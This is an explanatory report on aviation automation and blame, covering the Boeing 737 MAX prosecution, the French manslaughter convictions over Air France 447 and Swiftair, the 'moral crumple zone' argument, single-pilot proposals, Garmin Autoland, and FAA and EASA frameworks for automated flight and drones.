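Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires airliner manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, including how it works and how it can fail. The Aircraft Evaluation Group had lacked this type of information. The law also barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying new airliners without an alerting system that helps crews prioritise their responses. Before that deadline, Congress exempted the two MAX versions still awaiting approval and instead required Boeing to make other safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

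### The criminal case against Boeing

In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The charge concerned what its employees had told the Aircraft Evaluation Group about MCAS, not the design of the software or the decision to rely on one sensor. Boeing admitted responsibility, and prosecutors agreed to drop the case after three years if the company met conditions including setting up a programme to prevent fraud. In 2022 a Texas jury acquitted a former Boeing pilot, the only individual to stand trial over the matter.

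On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, as a lawyer for the victims' families recounts in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). That May, prosecutors said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance programme. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the two sides then negotiated a guilty plea, which the judge rejected in December 2024.

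In May 2025 prosecutors agreed not to pursue the case. In exchange, Boeing committed $1.1 billion to fines, compensation, and safety and quality improvements, and the deal let it choose its own compliance consultant, Fortune (2025) reported. The prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing and spare it further punishment. A lawyer for Boeing said that more than 60 victims' families supported the deal, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*, but others fought it. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. He found the opposing families' arguments compelling but concluded that he could not block the dismissal, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

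The Fifth Circuit refused to revive the case in March 2026. It held that prosecutors had not violated the families' right to be consulted, and that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. In May, it declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Payments from a $444.5 million fund for the victims' families were due to begin in September (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*). The estate of each of the 346 people killed is entitled to an equal share of this fund, which is in addition to a $500 million fund set up under the 2021 agreement. Boeing has admitted misleading the regulator about MCAS, but no jury has decided whether the company committed a crime.

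## Who answers for an automated crash: the courts, 2019 to 2026

The US case against Boeing ended without a verdict. French courts took seventeen years to reach one over Air France 447. Their rulings test a well-known argument about who takes the blame when an automated system fails.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation, even if nobody intends this. She used the term for cases in which people wrongly hold someone responsible "who had limited control over the behavior of an automated or autonomous system".

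Air France 447 is one of her two main examples, along with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. She accepted that the pilots made a fatal mistake, but argued that years of supervising automation had left them badly placed to take over in an emergency. She also contrasted the BEA's final report, which described many causes, with the American news coverage of it. CNN's story led with the pilots' loss of understanding. It reported only in its second half that Airbus had recognised a problem with icing in the speed probes and that replacement had begun.

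Elish thought certification also pushed blame toward the pilot. If an autopilot hands over control and gives the pilot the specified time to respond, it has officially worked, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. The guidance she cites is for small aircraft, but the tests for airliners used the same basic assumption.

Elish misdescribes the Airbus controls when she writes that in normal law the autopilot's decisions "trump any action by the pilot". A pilot in normal law can disconnect the autopilot at any time but cannot overrule envelope protection, which is separate software. The crew of Flight 447 lost both the autopilot and the stall protection. Elish treats these as one loss, and so understates how much control the pilots had before the failure. Her broader point still holds, because the crew had to take over just as they lost a safeguard.

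Elish did not expect a moral crumple zone after every automated accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software led to six known massive overdoses in the 1980s. When the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault, and the press blamed the computer. She concluded that crumple zones tend to form immediately after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has worked out what happened.

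The Therac-25's operators could tell that the machine had malfunctioned only from patients' reports of pain. In Elish's view, the Air France pilots had enough information to react, but the system had left them poorly equipped to use it. The Therac-25 also malfunctioned, whereas the Airbus responded to the blocked probes as designed. People are more likely to blame the operator when there is no obvious malfunction.

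Elish wrote about public blame, mainly in the United States, and said legal liability was beyond the scope of her article. But she expected public perceptions to affect legal decisions through press coverage and official accident reports. The French proceedings are a good place to look for that effect.

### From dismissal to conviction

The two companies at first disagreed about the pilots' share of the blame. Airbus asked for a second expert opinion, and the resulting 2014 report attributed the crash to the crew's "inappropriate reaction". Air France and the victims' association challenged the report, and the Paris appeal court annulled it in November 2015 because of a procedural error (Trevidic, *Crash du Rio-Paris*, 2015). By the time of the trials, both companies denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error.

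The key dates come from a summary by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), the city's appeal court:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 August 2019 | Investigating judges dismiss the case |
| 12 May 2021 | The appeal court sends both companies to trial |
| 17 April 2023 | The trial court acquits both |
| 27 April 2023 | Prosecutors appeal |
| 29 September to 27 November 2025 | The appeal court hears the case |
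| 21 May 2026 | The appeal court convicts both of involuntary manslaughter |

In 2023 the trial court found that Airbus and Air France had been imprudent in some respects but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors had asked that court to drop the charges. They still appealed, to let the full legal process run its course, according to France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). At the second trial they asked for convictions.

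Causation mattered so much because French law allows a company to be convicted for ordinary negligence that contributed indirectly to a death, provided that the link between the two is certain. Under article 121-3 of the penal code, an individual who contributes only indirectly is guilty only if the fault was deliberate or particularly serious. This makes it easier to convict a company than its managers. No individual faced prosecution over Flight 447, according to AeroXplorer's *After 17 Years and Two Trials, a Paris Court Has Finally Found*, and the head of a Brazilian victims' association was outraged that no executive had been held to account.

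The court fined Airbus and Air France €225,000 each, the maximum. French law caps a company's fine at five times the €45,000 maximum for an individual. Some outlets mistakenly reported the fine as €225,000 per passenger, or nearly €49 million for each company. The actual fine equals a few minutes' revenue for either company, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

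### The six faults

The appeal court found four faults by Airbus and two by Air France, and listed them in the Cour d'appel de Paris's *Les fautes retenues*:

| Company | Fault | What the court thought would otherwise have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | The cockpit display showed no message explaining where the failure came from | The crew could have reacted correctly in the first seconds |
| Airbus | It had not introduced its stall recovery procedure before the accident | The crew could have recovered from the stall |
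| Airbus | It kept the loss of speed readings rated "major" instead of "hazardous" | The European regulator could have ordered new procedures and training, or grounded the aircraft |
| Airbus | It was slow to tell airlines what it knew about probe icing | Airlines could have warned and trained their crews sooner |
| Air France | It gave its crews no suitable training for this situation | The crew could have responded to the failure |
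| Air France | It made too little use of its own crews' reports of icing in 2008 and 2009 | Pilots would have had the information they needed |

The evidence for these faults is uneven. The BEA had also criticised the cockpit messages, yet the crew did not call for the right procedure even though the pilot monitoring quickly noticed the loss of the speed readings. A clearer message might have saved seconds, but the crew also needed to know what to do next.

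The court relied on experts who said that the aircraft could still have recovered from the stall at 35,000 feet. The BEA thought it was already too late when the aircraft fell back through about that height. Perhaps the experts meant that recovery was physically possible, and the BEA meant that this crew could not have managed it. Either way, a recovery procedure helps only pilots who recognise that the aircraft has stalled.

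The finding on severity is the most open to dispute. It depends on what the regulator would have done with a different rating, and EASA confirmed the "major" rating even after the crash. In the court's favour, EASA relied on test pilots who were expecting the failure, and the BEA doubted the assumptions behind the rating.

The findings on training and information are stronger, because the companies knew things that they did not pass on effectively. Air France's representative, Pascal Weil, told the appeal court that the airline had the means to provide high-altitude training but had not done so because it "sincerely believed it was unnecessary". That may show good faith, which is not a defence to negligence.

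### Why the pilots' errors did not break the causal chain

Airbus argued that the pilots' mistakes were the sole cause of the crash, and that nothing the company had done earlier could therefore be a legal cause of the deaths. Some evidence supports this, since other crews with much the same equipment had lost their speed readings and kept their aircraft within safe limits.

The court held that the faults it had found against Airbus ruled this defence out from the start. Its summary states that conclusion in one sentence, but its description of the faults shows the reasoning. For nearly every fault, the court described the harm as a crew left unable to react properly. On that view, the pilots' errors were the means by which the companies' negligence led to the deaths, not an independent event that interrupted its effects. A company with a duty to prepare pilots for an emergency can hardly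 escape liability by showing that unprepared pilots handled it badly.

The court said that each fault had contributed in an "indirect but certain" way to the situation that made the deaths possible. Presiding judge Sylvie Madec said the trial court had overlooked the causal chain within which the pilots acted, according to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026).

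To convict, the appeal court needed to find only that each company's negligence was one certain cause of the crash, but it called the companies "solely and entirely responsible". Although it did not rule out that the pilots had made errors, Madec said that they had gone as far as their abilities allowed and that "nothing can be held against them". That is a reasonable moral judgement about people who faced a failure nobody had trained them for. It is harder to defend as an account of the causes, because the aircraft would not have stalled if the pilot flying had stopped pulling back on the stick.

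The ruling does not overturn the accident report, because the BEA and the court had different jobs. The BEA was looking for ways to prevent another accident, and its interim report *Rapport d'étape n° 2* (2009) states that the investigation was not meant to establish fault or assess anyone's responsibility. The BEA could therefore put the crew's inputs at the centre of its account without implying that the crew deserved punishment, although newspapers often read it that way.

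### The appeals

Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. Airbus (2026) objected that the conviction contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' earlier submissions, but did not mention that prosecutors had since changed their position. Air France pointed out that its criminal liability had "previously been ruled out twice". Simon Ndiaye, a lawyer for Airbus, said the judgment had nothing to do with "justice, the law, or safety".

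The convictions are not final. The Court of Cassation decides whether the lower court applied the law correctly, without rehearing the evidence. It can uphold the judgment, or annul it and send the case to another appeal court. Alain Jakubowicz, a lawyer for victims' families, told Reuters that another full trial was possible. The judges could still reach a different answer to the central legal question, which is whether a chain of indirect negligence can be a certain cause of a crash when the pilots' own actions came last.

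The main French airline pilots' union, SNPL, had joined the case as a civil party, a status that lets victims and some associations take part in a French criminal trial. In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), SNPL welcomed a ruling that did not reduce the crash to an isolated human error. The union has an obvious interest in that outcome. The victims' association had no professional reason to defend the crew, but its president, Daniele Lamy, also said the ruling had "rehabilitated" the pilots.

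### Swiftair, 2026

Four months later a Paris court convicted another airline over a crash in which automation had played a part. On 24 July 2014 a McDonnell Douglas MD-83, which the Spanish airline Swiftair was operating for Air Algérie, crashed in northern Mali on its way from Ouagadougou to Algiers. All 116 people on board died.

French investigators concluded that ice had probably blocked pressure sensors on the engines. The false readings made the automatic throttle hold the power too low. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot kept raising the nose to maintain altitude until the wings stalled, and the crew did not recover from the stall. Unlike the Air France computers, these systems did not hand control back to the crew when the readings went wrong.

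On 28 September 2026 the court found that Swiftair's negligence in training the crew had "contributed with certainty" to the accident and fined the airline the maximum of €225,000, according to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026). A representative of the victims' families said that the airline had tried to blame the pilots, the autopilot and Boeing, which had bought the aircraft's manufacturer in 1997.

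Spanish courts had dismissed a case over the same crash, and Swiftair's lawyers complained that the French prosecution ignored this. ch-aviation's *Spain's Swiftair faces backlash from AH5017 crash victims* reported that the airline had also asked for the European Union's top court to consider whether France could try it. The same evidence therefore led to a conviction in France and no trial in Spain. The Swiftair ruling came from a court of first instance, the level at which Airbus and Air France had won in 2023.

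### When the pilot survives

All the pilots in the Air France and Swiftair crashes died, and French prosecutors cannot charge the dead. The trials could therefore establish whether the companies were guilty, but not whether the pilots were. This makes cases with surviving pilots an important comparison.

Captain Michel Asseline, who survived the crash of an Air France A320 at the Habsheim air show in 1988, maintained that the aircraft had not responded properly to his commands. A French court convicted him of involuntary manslaughter in 1997, and an appeal court lengthened his sentence to ten months in prison and ten months on probation. The trial court also convicted his co-pilot, two Air France officials and the president of the flying club that organized the show, but not Airbus. The case is a poor example of a moral crumple zone, because Asseline was flying by hand and had chosen to make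 a very low, slow pass.

A case from Italy is closer to what Elish had in mind. In August 2005 a Tuninter ATR 72 ran out of fuel and ditched off Sicily, killing 16 of the 39 people on board. Mechanics had fitted a fuel gauge meant for the smaller ATR 42, so it showed much more fuel than the tanks contained. The crew had missed a discrepancy between the gauge and the refuelling records. In 2009 a court in Palermo sentenced both pilots to ten years in prison for manslaughter, and five other employees, including the head of the airline, to eight or nine years. The pilots received the longest sentences, even though other people had installed the wrong gauge. But this wasn't a pure case of a moral crumple zone, because the organisation didn't escape blame.

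The clearest support for Elish's argument is the road accident she used to introduce it. In March 2018 one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the company had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever that software was driving. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

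In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminally charging Uber, although the company had designed the driver's job around hours of passive monitoring and had turned off a safeguard against lapses in that monitoring. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was charged with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Police had said she was streaming a television show on her phone before the collision, so she was at least partly to blame.

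### Who pays the families

Criminal courts decide whom to punish, but a different set of rules governs compensation. On most international flights the Montreal Convention of 1999, the successor to the Warsaw Convention, makes the airline responsible for passengers' deaths and injuries. It works in two stages:

1. Up to a limit, the airline must pay for proven losses from an accident on board, even if nobody was negligent. The limit was 100,000 special drawing rights (a unit based on several currencies) at the time of the Air France crash. Since December 2024 it has been 151,880, or roughly $200,000 per passenger.
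2. Above the limit there is no fixed cap. The airline can avoid paying the rest only by proving that neither it nor its employees were negligent, or that somebody else's negligence was the sole cause.

In both stages the airline can pay less if the passenger was partly to blame. Families do not have to prove that a pilot made a mistake, so they can receive money long before a court decides what caused the crash. According to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026), Air France paid €17,500 per victim in 2009. European law requires airlines to make an advance payment of about that size after a death, but this payment does not settle the full claim.

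The convention changes who gains from blaming the pilot. Because pilots are employees, an airline that blames its crew gives up its best defence against paying more than the limit. The convention does not cover manufacturers, so families or the airline must sue them under ordinary liability law, where a manufacturer can still argue that the pilots caused the crash. The pilots themselves seldom have to pay. If a family sues one personally, the pilot can generally rely on the same conditions and limits as the airline.

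A pilot's responsibility for a flight is therefore mostly not financial. A pilot who survives a crash can lose a licence or a career and, in some countries, be jailed, but the employer and its insurers compensate the families.

### How well Elish's claim holds up

The French appeal court convicted the companies that built and operated the aircraft, and declined to hold anything against the crew. Its ruling would refute a claim that courts always blame the operator to protect the technology. Elish does not go that far, but she comes close when she writes that courts have consistently treated the pilot's authority as the "ultimate designation of liability". The earlier American autopilot cases were too mixed to support that statement, and the French convictions also count against it.

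Her main argument was about public blame after an accident, and the rulings are compatible with it. The American coverage she analysed appeared in 2012, fourteen years before the conviction, and she had predicted that slow, thorough inquiries would make a crumple zone less likely. The case also offers some support for her view that such blame can influence formal proceedings. The annulled expert report and Airbus's defence both gave accounts centred on the pilots, although the 2023 acquittal was based on the lack of a definite causal link.

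The 737 MAX fits her account less neatly. Both crashes were highly publicised, and MCAS responded to false readings much as Boeing had designed it to, so two of her conditions were present. Some commentators blamed the crews, but by the time regulators grounded the aircraft after the second crash, much of the world's attention was on Boeing. Two similar crashes within five months made it difficult to treat either one as a single crew's mistake. This suggests that a moral crumple zone also forms more easily when an accident looks like a one-off.

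These cases better fit a narrower version of the claim. The operator is the easiest person to blame at first, and can still be prosecuted if he or she survives. Responsibility can later shift to the manufacturer and the airline, but only if someone can show what they knew and failed to act on. In the Air France case, much of that evidence came from the airline's own pilots, who had been reporting iced-up probes for a year before the crash.

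## Proposals for fewer pilots and for machines in command, 2020 to 2026

The airliners in these court cases all carried at least two pilots. Since about 2020, manufacturers, airlines and drone companies have proposed several ways to manage with fewer:

- **One pilot in cruise.** Two pilots are on board, but one sleeps during the cruise while the other flies alone. Regulators call this extended minimum-crew operations.
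- **Single-pilot airliners.** One pilot flies from departure to arrival.
- **One person, many aircraft.** Someone, usually on the ground, supervises several aircraft at once and deals with whatever the automation can't.
- **Drones run by a company.** The operator answers for the flights, and nobody involved needs a pilot's licence.

An airliner with one pilot would still have a captain. A fleet of drones might have nobody who commands any particular flight.

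### One pilot awake

Airlines put three or four pilots on very long flights so that some can rest while two stay at the controls. If one pilot could handle the cruise alone, some of these flights would need only two pilots. Reuters reported in 2021 that Airbus and Cathay Pacific were working on single-pilot cruising for the A350.

The manufacturers argue that the cruise is quiet, the autopilot flies it, and new equipment and procedures could make up for the missing pilot. European rules already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. Airbus has also automated much more than the cruise. FLYER shows an A350 that taxied, took off and landed by itself while its two pilots held their hands over the controls.

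EASA commissioned a study of whether the idea could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on interviews with industry, a large survey, and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. The procedure they tested worked like this:

1. The crew checks that the autopilot is engaged, that nothing important has failed and that no bad weather lies ahead.
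2. After a briefing, one pilot leaves the cockpit to rest. The whole period lasts 150 minutes, including time to wake up and catch up.
3. If a serious problem arises, the pilot flying ends the rest period early.
4. The woken pilot may not act or join in decisions for 15 minutes, because people think poorly just after waking.
5. The pilots brief each other and go back to working as a pair.

Most participants had difficulty keeping to the 15-minute wait, and they thought it especially unrealistic if the sleeper was the pilot in command. A captain who kept final authority while asleep and woke to an emergency would have to stay out of it for the first 15 minutes. Even that wait may be too short, since earlier research suggests that the grogginess can last 35 minutes. On Air France 447, the captain returned within two minutes and was probably already too late.

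In the experiments, one pilot handling a passenger's medical emergency alone chose the wrong airport to divert to. The pilots corrected the mistake only after the other returned and they worked through the decision together. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as without one, but by then the pilot who had been resting was awake and in the cockpit. Few pilots took part in that experiment, so it could easily have missed a difference.

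The researchers were also worried that the lone pilot might fall ill. In an earlier simulation study, a colleague took about 90 seconds on average to notice. Cameras and heart monitors are less accurate than a colleague, who can see sweating or odd behaviour and ask about it. Software could look for illogical inputs, but a pilot may make no inputs during a long cruise. The lone pilot also has to stay strapped in, but healthy pilots go only a little over two hours between toilet breaks.

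Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equal level of safety. They did not conclude that the idea is dangerous. The researchers could not estimate how well the systems meant to support the lone pilot would work, because the manufacturers had not given them details.

EASA accepted the conclusion for current cockpit designs. Its rulemaking now focuses on advanced cockpit technology for flights with two pilots, and it will consider smaller crews only if experience on those flights shows that the technology improves safety. In *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025), the trade publication afm.aero called this a temporary pause and expected Airbus to continue its research.

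In September 2026 the FAA withdrew an exemption that let a single pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, which are much smaller than airliners. It cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the exemption's conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). The exemption had lasted 40 years, and its withdrawal affected roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). A month later the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, supported looking for another way to allow such flights (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*). The noncompliance matters for airliners too, because every reduced-crew proposal depends on people following strict conditions.

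### The two camps

Pilots' organisations oppose all of this for airliners. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European pilots' unions, concluded from EASA's study that plans for single-pilot airliners had stalled for now. A statement credited to the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* called the outcome "a clear validation" of pilots' concerns, but not a final verdict.

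The best argument for keeping a second pilot is that he or she does useful work on every flight, by catching slips, sharing the workload and noticing when a colleague is unwell. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that replaces this cross-checking. Software can check predictable tasks, but a lone pilot must check his or her own judgement, and people are bad at spotting their own mistakes. However, Asiana 214 crashed with three pilots in the cockpit, so a second pilot does not guarantee that mistakes are caught.

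Manufacturers and automation developers can point to a long record of success. The FAA credits automation with reducing loss of control, mid-air collisions and crashes into terrain. Human error plays a part in most of the remaining accidents, and a computer does not get tired or bored. The pilots who flew alone in the European experiment reported boredom throughout. A rule that always requires two people could also delay equipment that would save lives.

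Pilots' unions and manufacturers both have money at stake. The unions are protecting their members' jobs as well as passengers. In *Safety Starts With 2*, the International Transport Workers' Federation calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation" and warns that cuts to cabin crew, ground staff and controllers will follow. Manufacturers want to sell airlines an aircraft that is cheaper to crew. But Rutten and colleagues expected no savings unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they saw no sign of that.

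### Do pilots make flights safer?

Accident statistics make pilots look worse than they are. Investigators write long reports about pilots' fatal mistakes, but hardly anyone hears about the problems pilots fix, because those flights land normally.

In its 2013 report, the Flight Deck Automation Working Group estimated from observations of normal airline operations that crews managed an aircraft malfunction on about 20 per cent of flights. In 2019, NASA researchers led by Jon Holbrook compared this figure with the number of accidents. Airliners made about 244 million departures from 2007 to 2016 and had 388 accidents. If human error contributed to 80 per cent of those accidents, it played a part in about 310. At that 20 per cent rate, crews managed a malfunction on about 49 million flights, or roughly 157,000 for each accident involving human error.

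That ratio overstates the case for pilots. Many malfunctions are so minor that the aircraft would have landed safely if the crew had ignored them, and software could have handled others. Nobody knows how many flights would have crashed without a pilot, which is the number needed to settle the question. The ratio also can't be used to compare having one pilot with having two.

Individual flights show more clearly what pilots can do that automation can't. No computer on the US Airways A320 would have directed the aircraft to land on the Hudson River. Air France 447, however, would have flown on with little change in height if the pilot flying had barely touched the stick. Pilots are most valuable in situations the designers did not plan for, and they are a liability when they misread a situation that the aircraft could have survived unaided. This is a good reason to keep a capable person on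 board. The case for a second person depends more on cross-checking and the risk of one pilot becoming incapacitated, where the European study is small but directly relevant.

### When the danger is a pilot

On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525, an A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit during the cruise. The co-pilot locked the door and set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet. About ten minutes later the aircraft flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The BEA concluded that the co-pilot had crashed it deliberately. Two weeks before the crash a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment for him, but nobody told the airline.

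While another man crashed the aircraft, its pilot in command was outside the cockpit, trying to get through a door built to keep hijackers out. He had full legal authority over the flight but no control of it, and the autopilot followed the inputs of the man at the controls.

People use the Germanwings crash to argue for both more and less automation. An aircraft that rejected commands to fly into a mountain would probably have saved everyone on board. But the same aircraft might reject a sensible command because of false data, much as the Qantas A330 pitched down when nothing was wrong. The lesson is clearer for the cruise proposal, which would leave one pilot alone for up to two and a half hours at a time. The Germanwings co-pilot was alone because his captain had stepped out. After the crash, EASA advised airlines to keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, but in 2016 it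 let them decide based on their own risk assessments.

It is unclear whether Air India Flight 171 belongs in the same category. The Boeing 787 crashed just after take-off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. According to a preliminary report issued that July by India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, the two engine fuel switches moved from "run" to "cutoff" about a second apart, seconds after the aircraft left the ground. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he did not. Both switches were back at "run" within about 14 seconds, too late for the engines to recover.

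The bureau did not say who or what had moved the switches, or whether the movement was deliberate. It mentioned a 2018 FAA bulletin saying that the locking feature on similar switches could disengage, and noted that Air India had not carried out the optional inspections the bulletin suggested. Given those findings, the crash is not evidence for either side of the argument about pilots.

### An aircraft that takes over

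Some small aircraft can already land themselves if their pilot collapses. Garmin, a US manufacturer of cockpit equipment, won its first approval for an emergency system called Autoland in 2020. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot seems unresponsive. It chooses an airport based on weather, terrain, fuel and runway length, broadcasts its plan over the radio, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. Autoland chooses the runway and sets up the approach itself, whereas the crew does both when an airliner lands automatically in fog.

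Garmin says Autoland was first used from start to finish in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air turboprop with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland took over, announced over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

The announcement was wrong, though early news stories repeated it. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, both pilots had put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious. The system had started automatically because of the low cabin pressure. The crew could have switched it off but chose to leave it on and monitor it, because they were in cloud above mountains, with icing and an unexplained failure.

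According to their employer, the pilots remained in command throughout, because they judged that the system was the safest option and could still change their minds. They had less choice than a captain normally has. The operator described the system as all or nothing, so the crew could not let it fly while they picked a different airport. The system was also wrong about the pilots' condition. That did no harm here, but designers of an airliner that takes over from its pilot would have to consider the risk of its computer wrongly classifying a healthy captain as unconscious.

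### The FAA's four categories

Talk of "autonomous aircraft" hides most of these distinctions. In the FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), the agency classifies individual tasks instead of whole aircraft:

| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot supervise? | Can the pilot do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
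| Alternative | Yes, but perhaps not in all conditions | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes, in all conditions | No | No |

An ordinary autopilot fits the supervised category, because the pilot must watch it and be able to take over. Autoland fits the alternative category better, because it is meant to work with nobody watching, but a conscious pilot can still fly the aircraft. One aircraft can have tasks in all four categories.

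The last category, autonomous automation, has the strictest requirement. It must recognise every possible operating condition and respond properly, because nobody can step in. The FAA admits that when tasks become autonomous, pilots may be unable to manage situations the designers did not foresee. It also says no method yet exists for deciding which skills pilots could safely stop learning.

The FAA's framework divides responsibility along familiar lines. The manufacturer must design systems that work as intended, given how pilots can be expected to behave. The pilot must conduct the flight safely with those systems in the conditions that actually occur, and the operator must support the pilot. The requirement to account for pilot behavior is especially important after the 737 MAX accidents. The framework sets out principles and vocabulary but does not change any rule.

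One FAA principle is that automation is "a tool, not a person". The agency wants designers to avoid words such as "teaming" and "assistant", which can mislead pilots about what a system can do.

### Delegating everything except accountability

The FAA leaves open what becomes of the pilot in command when the automation makes the decisions. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control* (Blanks, Cook and colleagues), a white paper from the standards body ASTM International, addresses that question. It uses "authority" to mean the power to give orders or make decisions, "responsibility" to mean the duty to carry out an assigned task, and "accountability" to mean the obligation to answer for what was done.

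They argue that people can delegate authority and responsibility to a machine, but that only a person or an organisation can be accountable. They think accountability should logically stay with the operator, which buys the automation, configures it and writes the procedures. They compare this to maintenance, where an airline that sends an engine to an outside repair shop still has to make sure the shop does the work properly.

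This works only if the operator can examine what it is responsible for. Blanks and colleagues therefore want automation that explains how it makes decisions and that the operator can adjust to its own procedures. An airline may find a learned decision rule much harder to inspect than a repaired engine, and Blanks and colleagues accept that manufacturers will have to define the limits of their systems.

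Blanks and colleagues think automation could take over all the work of the pilot flying without taking over the powers of the pilot in command. The hardest power to transfer is the right to break the rules in an emergency, which belongs to the pilot and not to the company. They ask whether a pilot could exercise this right in advance, by programming a response before the flight. They don't answer, but the law gives pilots the right because rule-makers cannot foresee every emergency, and a pilot writing instructions before the flight cannot either.

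Two contributors work for Wing, a drone delivery company, and Wisk, which is developing a pilotless air taxi. Their companies need regulators to accept some version of this argument. The argument is still demanding for the industry, because it leaves the operator with no pilot to blame.

### Drones without a pilot in command

The FAA has gone furthest in this direction with drones. Since 2016, US rules for small commercial drones have required a certified remote pilot in command. In August 2025 the FAA proposed new rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the sight of anyone on the ground.

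Part 108 would not require a remote pilot's certificate, according to Mondaq's *FAA Proposes New Rule to Normalize Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. The company operating the drones would appoint an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety and security and, where needed, flight coordinators to oversee the aircraft directly. Both jobs would require training but not an FAA license, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. Companies would need a permit for lower-risk flights and a certificate for larger drones or fleets.

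The proposal would move responsibility from a pilot to an organisation. Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here* calls this a major shift and the proposal's most important implication. One named person would still be responsible, but for all the company's operations rather than for a single flight. This change suits a business in which one coordinator may watch many drones, but it also removes the person whose own licence and safety depend on how a particular flight goes.

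The US pilots' union ALPA and the private pilots' group AOPA object to the lighter training in the FAA's proposed Part 108 drone rule and doubt that drones can reliably detect and avoid other aircraft, according to FLYING Magazine's *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal*. A coalition that includes AOPA has asked the FAA to certify key personnel, Moore reported for AOPA. These groups also have an interest in the outcome, because the proposal would require some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. The FAA received more than 3,000 comments on the proposal, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025).

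The FAA's Part 108 rule is not yet law, and its provisions on responsibility could still change. The final rule went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026, and Congress had set a deadline of 7 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA missed that deadline, and the rule was still under review on 8 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

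### Europe's levels for AI

EASA is writing rules specifically for AI. EASA (2026) described its approach in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, and sorted AI by its relationship with the person using it:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps a person understand a situation or decide |
| 2 | Works with a person and takes some decisions or actions under that person's oversight |
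| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time |

These levels describe how people and AI divide the work, whereas the FAA asks whether a pilot must supervise each task and could still do it. EASA has also published guidance on "human-AI teaming", one of the terms the FAA wants designers to avoid.

In November 2025, EASA proposed its first AI rules, which cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. It was still reviewing the public comments in September 2026, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation. A cockpit system shown at EASA's conference that September helps crews compare their options. Its maker, Kairós, promised that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". That is less certain in practice, since many pilots in the automation bias experiments followed a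 computer that was wrong.

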